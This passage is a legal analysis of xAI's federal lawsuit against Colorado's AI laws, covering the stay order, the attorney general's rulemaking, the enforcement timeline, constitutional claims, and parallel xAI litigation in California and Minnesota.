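They also have to protect users they know are minors, for example by taking technically feasible steps to prevent sexually explicit content and statements that simulate emotional dependence.

xAI may care more about this law than about SB 26-189, since Grok is a consumer chatbot. If the order does not cover HB 26-1263, the attorney general can enforce it against xAI from the first day.

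The order covers a new law only if it replaces or amends SB24-205. HB 26-1263 deals mostly with a different problem, and the parties could have mentioned it if they wanted it covered. The bill had been pending since February and had passed the House on April 21, three days before they filed their motions. The replacement for SB24-205 was not yet a bill, so they had to describe it in general terms.

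xAI would still have something to argue. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) places the chatbot law in Part 17 of the state's consumer protection act, the part that SB24-205 created. An April version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), would have added to that part. The attorney general's own rulemaking page says that the chatbot law "amends" it. The two laws also overlap a little, because SB24-205 required companies to make sure consumers knew when they were dealing with AI.

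A court would probably not accept this argument. Adding a chatbot law to the same part of the statutes is different from changing what SB24-205 required, and neither xAI nor the United States had sued over child safety or suicide protocols. But the argument is good enough that a cautious attorney general might ask the court before enforcing the chatbot law against xAI.

### How the rules took shape

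Weiser kept to his April plan not to write rules until the session ended. His office took informal comments until July 13, according to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page. On August 11, the office published draft rules for both new laws in a single package.

The most important question was when an AI output "materially influences" a decision, and the August notice offered two possible standards. Suppose a manager reviews an applicant's file, interview notes, and a ranking produced by software. Under the first standard, the ranking would count as a material influence unless its effect was trivial, even if the interview mattered more. Under the second, it might not count if the other information played a significantly larger role.

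The office chose the second standard in an interim draft dated October 6, according to Crenshaw, who welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Under the August version of that standard, an output is minor if it is "not a substantial factor" in the decision. SB24-205, the 2024 law, also used the term "substantial factor" but defined it much more broadly.

Crenshaw still objected to a presumption in the draft. If a decision-maker reviewed an output about a person and the decision agreed with it, the rules would presume that the output had materially influenced the decision. He argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. The criticism is fair, but the company can rebut the presumption, and it is much better placed than a rejected applicant to show how it reached its decision.

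The August draft also went beyond the statute's basic case, in which one company builds a tool and another uses it. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, notes that the draft extended obligations to "midstream" developers. The notice included a question about how to treat vendors that run a tool for someone else, such as a staffing agency that screens applicants for an employer.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups at the October 26 hearing wanted changes and complained about the short time to prepare. The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked instead for stronger rules.

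There was no sign of final rules by November 20. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison published that day, called California's regulations on similar technology "finalized" but used the statute to describe Colorado's requirements.

### When is xAI's motion due?

The date was not yet fixed, because Chung gave xAI 28 days from "final adoption" of the rules. Neither the August draft nor the October draft counts as final adoption, because both were proposals that the attorney general could still change.

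SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to follow Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how state agencies make rules. After the public hearing, the agency formally adopts the rule and publishes it. The rule ordinarily takes effect 20 days after publication of the text "as finally adopted," or on a later date that the rule sets. Adoption therefore comes before the effective date, and the 28 days most likely run from the day he formally adopts the rules.

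If he adopted them on the last day the statute allows, January 1, 2027, xAI's motion would be due on January 29. But according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the proposed rules would take effect on January 1, along with both laws. Under the usual 20-day rule, he would have to publish them by December 12 to meet that date. xAI's motion would then be due on January 9 at the latest.

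The order does not address rules adopted in stages. The attorney general could meet his statutory deadline by adopting only the two required sets and leaving the definition of "materially influence" for later. xAI might then argue that its 28 days to file a motion had not started, because the state had not finished implementing the law. Filing within 28 days of the first set and asking permission to add to the motion later would be safer. The attorney general's office has kept all the rules in one package so far, so the problem may never come up.

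### Going easy on companies he cannot yet pursue

Business groups had asked for more time to comply. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the office of the attorney general replied that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use "appropriate discretion" while companies came into compliance.

This is hard to reconcile with the stay, which does not distinguish between serious and minor violations. If the stay covers the new law and protects every company, as seems likely, the attorney general cannot open an investigation under SB 26-189 on January 1, even into an egregious and intentional violation. He has to wait for a violation that occurs after the cutoff date.

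The statement does not breach the order, because describing an enforcement policy does not start enforcement. The office may have meant it for the period after the cutoff date, when companies would still be adjusting. The statement would also make sense for the chatbot law from January 1. The office might instead believe that the order protects only xAI or does not cover the new act, which would be less favorable for companies. It has not explained how the statement relates to the order.

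Crenshaw complained that the statement would not bind anyone and gave businesses "nothing concrete to plan against." He asked for companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published, or else a grace period or staggered deadlines. His section on timing does not mention the stay, though the stay is a binding court order and goes further than the policy he criticized.

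The stay left companies' legal duties in place, so they still had good reason to want more. The delay Crenshaw wanted would have postponed the duties in the rules.

The new cure period adds some protection once the stay ends. If the court ruled on xAI's motion on March 1, 2027, the attorney general could pursue violations from March 16. If he sent a notice that day over a problem the company could fix, it would have until May 15 to fix it before he could sue.

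He probably could not send such notices earlier to start the 60 days sooner. The order also bars him from opening investigations, and he would usually need to investigate before accusing a company of a violation. He might argue that sending a notice does not start enforcement, because the act describes a notice as coming before an "enforcement action," but the bar on investigations would still apply.

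If a company broke the same requirement in February, during the stay, and again in late March, after it ended, the attorney general could call the second violation "repeated" and refuse the company a cure period. The company would answer that he was punishing it for protected conduct. He could reasonably reply that he was seeking penalties only for the March violation, and the order does not clearly stop him from considering the February one.

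### A new attorney general takes over

Weiser will probably not defend the new law against xAI's motion. The Colorado Sun reported that he was term-limited and that the winner of the November election would replace him. Jena Griswold, Colorado's Democratic secretary of state, won that election on November 3, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She beat the Republican Michael Allen. KOAA News 5's *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General* (2026) describes the campaign as focused on rights, public safety and federal policy.

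Colorado's constitution starts the new term on the second Tuesday in January, which is January 12, 2027, so Weiser would be in office for the new act's first eleven days. If he adopted the rules on January 1, xAI's motion would be due 17 days after Griswold became attorney general, and she would have to defend rules that Weiser wrote.

When an official sued in an official capacity leaves office, Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure automatically makes the successor the defendant, and the case continues. Nobody has to file a new complaint, and the judge doesn't have to issue an order. Later filings should use Griswold's name, but a mistake in the name doesn't matter unless it affects someone's substantial rights.

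Chung addressed the ban to "the defendant" and not to Weiser by name, so Griswold could not ignore it because she had never agreed to it. If she wanted to enforce the new act sooner, she would have to ask the court to change the order, and she could point out that the legislature had rewritten the law since Weiser made the deal. xAI and the United States would answer that the order expressly anticipated a rewrite.

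Griswold would have much more freedom to change Weiser's enforcement policy. His promise to concentrate on egregious and intentional violations does not bind a successor, so companies that rely on it would be depending on her to keep it.

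## What did the stay leave for the court to decide?

The April order did not decide any of xAI's constitutional claims or the Justice Department's equal protection case. Colorado has since replaced the challenged law, so the court will first have to decide how much of each claim still applies. xAI's objections to forced disclosures and to regulation of business outside Colorado have the best chance of surviving, while the equal protection claims have lost most of their basis.

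The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows no answer from Colorado to either complaint, so one can only infer the state's defenses from earlier cases and from what other states have argued against xAI.

### Can a court still rule on a repealed law?

Federal courts decide only live disputes. A case becomes moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference, as usually happens when a challenged law is repealed. Under the main exception, called voluntary cessation, a defendant can't end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct if it could easily start again.

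In *Northeastern Florida Chapter of the Associated General Contractors v. City of Jacksonville* (1993), the city had repealed a program that reserved some contracts for minority-owned businesses and replaced it with a similar one. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the contractors' case was not moot, because the new program disadvantaged them in the same basic way. But in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. City of New York* (2020), after New York changed a rule limiting where licensed owners could take their handguns, the Court held that the challenge to the old rule was moot. It left the lower courts to deal with any challenge to the new rule.

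xAI can rely on *Jacksonville* for any duty it challenged that Colorado's rewrite, SB 26-189, keeps. The New York case is the closer match for duties the legislature dropped. It would be hard to portray the repeal as a trick to escape the lawsuit, even though Polis signed it only 35 days after xAI sued, because he and Weiser had been asking for changes since 2024.

Under the order, xAI must amend its complaint "if necessary." The repeal has made an amendment necessary because a judge can't block enforcement of SB 26-189 based on a complaint that doesn't mention it.

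If SB24-205 technically took effect on June 30, part of the original dispute might remain for the court to decide. But xAI faces little risk from past violations unless the order's protection ends with the lawsuit.

If the case becomes moot, xAI could also be unable to recover its legal fees, which it has asked the state to pay. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that drivers who had won a preliminary injunction against a Virginia law could not recover fees, because the state repealed the law before a final judgment. xAI has not won even a preliminary injunction.

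### Is designing a chatbot a form of speech?

xAI's main First Amendment claim is that building Grok involves expressive choices, such as which training data to use and how the model should answer disputed questions. It compares these choices to designing a video game or curating a social media feed, both of which the U.S. Supreme Court has treated as speech. The duty of reasonable care, it argues, would have forced it to change them.

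The complaint gives an example from research on reducing bias. If the training data contains "he worked as an engineer," a developer might add "she worked as an engineer" to balance it. xAI says that every way to comply would have required changing the data, the model or its fine-tuning, and that users would then have received "sanitized" answers.

xAI also argues that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint. A model that answered questions about protein folding had no duty of care, but the same model did if an employer used it to assess applicants. The diversity exception, in xAI's view, then favored one side of a political argument. Laws that discriminate in this way usually face strict scrutiny, which means that the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored means of serving it.

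Colorado's best answer would be that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, and that any effect on speech was incidental. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which does not become a regulation of speech just because it would require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only." A score that ranks a job applicant looks more like part of a hiring decision than like an opinion. The state could add that the law covered only "unlawful" discrimination.

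xAI has a stronger argument about the model as a whole, because Grok is a general-purpose system and retraining it for hiring could change its answers on other subjects. But the company would need evidence that it could not comply in a narrower way, for example by testing and adjusting only a version that it sold for hiring.

Two of the arguments in xAI's complaint are also in tension. In its speech claim, xAI objects that SB24-205 went beyond intentional discrimination to cover statistical disparities. In one of its Commerce Clause claims, it says that existing federal and state laws "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. The state could use the second statement to argue that the law added less of a burden than xAI claims.

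This claim probably won't survive in its current form, since SB 26-189 has no duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI might try to revive it by attacking the new provision that divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. A developer is responsible only if the deployer used the technology as intended and it materially influenced the decision, according to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). xAI could argue that this still pushes it to adjust Grok. But the liability comes from older discrimination laws, which xAI named in its complaint as the less restrictive alternative Colorado should have relied on.

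### Can Colorado make developers describe their systems?

The claim about disclosures is stronger, because developers must still give deployers information about a system's uses, training data and known limitations. xAI argues that the First Amendment protects a company from being forced to state facts, as it does with opinions. It cites *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a 2025 decision from the same federal court in Colorado, to argue that a law requiring companies to disclose their products' risks must meet strict scrutiny.

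The state would probably rely on *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under *Zauderer*, laws that require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in commercial speech face a much easier test. California has made a similar argument against xAI in defending its law on training data disclosure. Its attorney general called the disclosures "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between AI models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

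xAI says that *Zauderer* covers only misleading advertising. It also argued that SB24-205's disclosures were neither factual nor uncontroversial, since a developer had to adopt Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination and then explain how it reduced the risk. Researchers disagree about how to measure bias, so any explanation would have taken a side.

That was a good argument against SB24-205, but it is much weaker against SB 26-189, which drops the definition. Describing the kinds of data in a training set does not require a view on racial justice. The complaint lists instructions for safe product use among the disclosures that courts have accepted as purely factual, and SB 26-189 requires developers to provide instructions. Disclosing "known limitations" might be more contentious, depending on how much detail the final rules require.

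xAI would also have to show that the new law covers Grok. 葉 reports that the act excludes certain natural-language tools, along with such things as calculators and databases. The company would need to explain why the exclusion does not apply to the products it sells to businesses. If Colorado agreed that Grok was exempt, xAI would have little left to sue over.

### How far can Colorado's law reach?

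xAI's complaint asks the court to imagine a health-care company with no offices in Colorado that buys Grok from xAI, which is in California. A Colorado resident visits one of the company's clinics in another state, and the clinic uses Grok in a medical decision about that person. xAI says SB24-205 would have applied, even though everything happened outside Colorado.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) poses a difficulty for xAI. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. A state law may therefore be allowed even if it has large effects elsewhere. But the Court distinguished such laws from those that directly regulate transactions outside the state, and xAI argues that SB24-205 directly regulates them.

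This argument has some support from a neighboring circuit. In June 2025, the Eighth Circuit kept in place an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because the law probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota," according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025). Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, so that decision does not bind a court there.

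Colorado could reply that its law covered only companies doing business in the state and was meant to protect its residents. It could also ask the judge to read the law as excluding the out-of-state clinic, or write that exclusion into its rules. Either would remove xAI's best example and leave the law intact for the many decisions that take place in Colorado.

This claim could easily survive the repeal, because it depends more on where Colorado's duties apply than on what they are. xAI would have to show that SB 26-189 also covers decisions made entirely outside Colorado.

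The related claim that the law burdens interstate commerce has weakened more. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court asks whether the burden is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. xAI's main evidence of a burden was that it might have to retrain Grok for the whole country. Documentation and instructions cost much less, and xAI can give them to Colorado customers without changing the product for anyone else.

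### Were the terms too vague?

A law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it however they like. xAI asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also asks whether one consumer's complaint would count as a "credible report" that a developer must pass on to the attorney general.

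The second question is more practical, because a wrong guess could have led to a penalty. xAI's complaint about "reasonable care" is less convincing, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for well over a century and allow more imprecision in business regulations with civil penalties than in criminal laws. Colorado would also say that the attorney general's rules could answer many of xAI's questions, though the company saw his power to write them as part of the problem.

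SB 26-189 drops most of the terms that xAI challenged. The obvious new target is "materially influences," which the rules are supposed to clarify. xAI could also object to the exceptions from the 60-day cure period for "knowing" and "repeated" violations. Crenshaw asked the attorney general to specify that these words mean systemic or uncorrected noncompliance, not isolated errors. If the final rules do this, xAI will have less to challenge.

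### Did the law push companies to discriminate?

xAI's equal protection claim is about the diversity exception. It says SB24-205 gave developers a choice between building a neutral model, with all the costs and legal risks of the law, and building one to increase diversity, which was exempt.

The choice was not very realistic for xAI, because a general-purpose chatbot could hardly meet the exception's "sole purpose" condition. The state could argue that the exception therefore did not harm xAI, and also that it required nothing of anyone and left other discrimination laws in place. Even so, a court might have applied strict scrutiny to the exception because it treated some race-conscious uses more favorably, and the legislature had made no findings to help justify it.

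The Justice Department's theory is broader. Proskauer quotes its argument that the law "compels AI developers and deployers to discriminate" by making them prevent the risk of unequal outcomes. The government says disparities in a system's results are inevitable. Suppose an employer's software recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. Fearing liability, the employer might raise women's scores until the rates matched, which the government calls "demographic calibration." That would treat applicants differently because of their sex.

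Some companies might have reacted that way, but the law did not require it. If the software marked people down for gaps in employment, the employer could drop that factor for everyone or show that it was necessary for the job. An unequal result did not by itself prove a violation. Colorado could also argue that the government's reasoning would threaten Title VII's disparate-impact rules.

That reply would not end the argument. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is consistent with equal protection. The Justice Department could use the Colorado case to raise that question, but it has a poor opportunity to do so under SB 26-189, which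 removed both the duty of care and the diversity exception.

The United States would therefore also need to amend its complaint, although the order does not require it to. Otherwise the attorney general could ask the court to dismiss the United States' case as moot. The United States might challenge the fault-sharing provision, but the pressure on companies under that provision comes mostly from Colorado's older discrimination laws, which neither plaintiff has challenged.

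The government's place in the case could also become less secure, because its right to join depended on xAI's equal protection claim. If xAI drops that claim, which would be sensible now that the diversity exception is gone, Colorado could argue that the government has no claim left to support. The government would reply that it was properly admitted in April and has its own complaint. It could also sue Colorado separately on other grounds, such as interstate commerce.

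### Why wait for the final rules?

Courts also avoid ruling on a dispute before it is ripe. A dispute is not ripe if it depends on events that may never happen or may happen differently than expected. Judges usually ask whether the legal issues are ready for a decision and how much waiting would harm the parties.

SB 26-189 was poorly suited to an early ruling because the attorney general was still revising the draft rules in October. Crenshaw noted that the October version had several "constructive revisions" in response to business groups' September comments. If xAI had filed its motion in September, the judge might have spent weeks on wording that was about to change. Once the attorney general adopts final rules, the court will have settled wording to rule on.

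Without the stay, xAI would have risked penalties before a judge could realistically rule if it had waited for the final rules, which Crenshaw expected only shortly before January 1.

The stay could also undermine xAI's right to sue. To challenge a law before anyone enforces it, a company needs a credible fear of enforcement, and the attorney general has agreed not to enforce this one. xAI can answer that the ban on enforcement ends two weeks after the ruling, and that he can then pursue new violations.

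A ruling in xAI's California case supports this. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge let xAI sue because the state had declined to disavow enforcement against the company. Colorado has only postponed enforcement, not disavowed it, and the attorney general's later statement that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional" violations is not a disavowal either.

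### What would xAI have to prove?

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the effects of Navy sonar on whales and other marine mammals. The plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to succeed on the merits
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction
- the balance of hardships favors it
- an injunction is in the public interest

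In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a looser standard under which a possibility of irreparable harm could be enough for a preliminary injunction. The Tenth Circuit applies *Winter* strictly. In *Diné Citizens Against Ruining Our Environment v. Jewell* (2016), a case about oil and gas drilling in New Mexico, it refused to let a strong showing on the other three parts of the test make up for a weaker case on the merits. It also demands more of a plaintiff that wants to change the status quo. Colorado might argue that blocking a law already in effect would do that, but the court usually defines the status quo as the last uncontested position before the dispute, which would favor xAI.

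The disclosure claim would probably be xAI's best option on the merits. Winning it might also satisfy the second requirement, irreparable harm, because courts generally treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable. xAI could also argue that it can't recover the cost of complying, since states are immune from most damages claims in federal court. The Tenth Circuit has accepted that kind of loss as irreparable.

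The stay complicates the question of harm. Colorado could argue that xAI has been free to ignore the new law without penalty, and that it would still have a cure period for many violations once enforcement began. xAI would reply that the date its protection ends depends on when the court rules, so denying the injunction would bring back the threat of enforcement within two weeks. xAI's reply seems right, at least if the company can identify a particular disclosure it would then have to make.

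The last two requirements largely merge when the defendant is the government. Colorado could stress the interests of people who need an explanation after losing a job or a loan. xAI could quote Chung's April finding that a pause "is in the public interest," but he made that finding when no one opposed the pause and before the new law existed.

### What happened in California and Minnesota?

xAI has asked courts in two other states for preliminary injunctions, and the trial judges refused both requests. The California judge doubted its legal arguments, and the Minnesota judge was not convinced that it faced irreparable harm. The Colorado agreement put off both questions.

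California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argued that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, and that the law would expose them to competitors and force xAI to speak. In March 2026, the court found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. PPC Land reports that the judge found xAI's trade secret claim too abstract.

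xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The court heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A ruling would not bind the Colorado court, but both laws require information about training data, so the judge would probably read it closely. Colorado's disclosures may be easier to defend because they go to business customers, who need them to use the product properly.

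The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes the institute's brief in favor of greater transparency. The institute, which defends free speech, argues that transparency laws can break AI companies' control over information about their systems. The First Amendment arguments therefore do not all favor xAI.

The Minnesota case, which challenged the state's ban on AI "nudification" tools, was about harm and timing. Governor Tim Walz signed the law on May 7, 2026, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, according to *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

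On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order, writing that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) found this reasoning odd because xAI faced penalties of up to $500,000 each time someone made a prohibited image. The article also acknowledged that xAI had not announced the restrictions on Grok it said the law would require.

According to AI Challenge Watch, Frank refused a preliminary injunction on September 4 on similar grounds, without discussing whether xAI was likely to win. He then refused to block the law during the appeal, Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

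The Eighth Circuit disagreed with that last decision and on October 2 put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) says the order was a single sentence with no explanation. It is therefore unclear whether the judges thought Frank was wrong about the delay or found the First Amendment claim more persuasive. They have not yet decided the appeal.

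In February, the same court upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

| | Colorado | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from signing to xAI's lawsuit | Almost 23 months | 15 months | Less than 3 months |
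| Trial court's response | Approved an agreed pause | Refused an injunction on the merits | Refused an injunction over delay and harm |
| Could the state enforce the law against xAI while it sued? | No | Yes | Yes, from August 1 to October 2 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Waiting for final rules | Waiting for the Ninth Circuit | Law on hold during the appeal |

xAI waited longest to sue in Colorado and got the most protection there. The Tenth Circuit treats delay as one factor among several, so the wait would not necessarily have defeated xAI if Weiser had opposed an injunction. The company could have said that the state kept promising to rewrite the law and had already moved the start date once.

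The agreement makes it much easier for xAI to defend the timing of its next motion. The company will probably be challenging SB 26-189 about eight months after Polis signed it, but the state agreed to that timetable and a judge ordered it, so a new attorney general could hardly blame xAI for waiting. xAI would lose that advantage if it missed the 28-day deadline.

Waiting may also help xAI choose its arguments. If the Ninth Circuit rules before the Colorado motion is due, the company can adjust its disclosure claim, or rely more on its interstate commerce argument if the ruling is unfavorable. It still has to prove both the merits of its case and harm, and the agreement contains no concession on either point.
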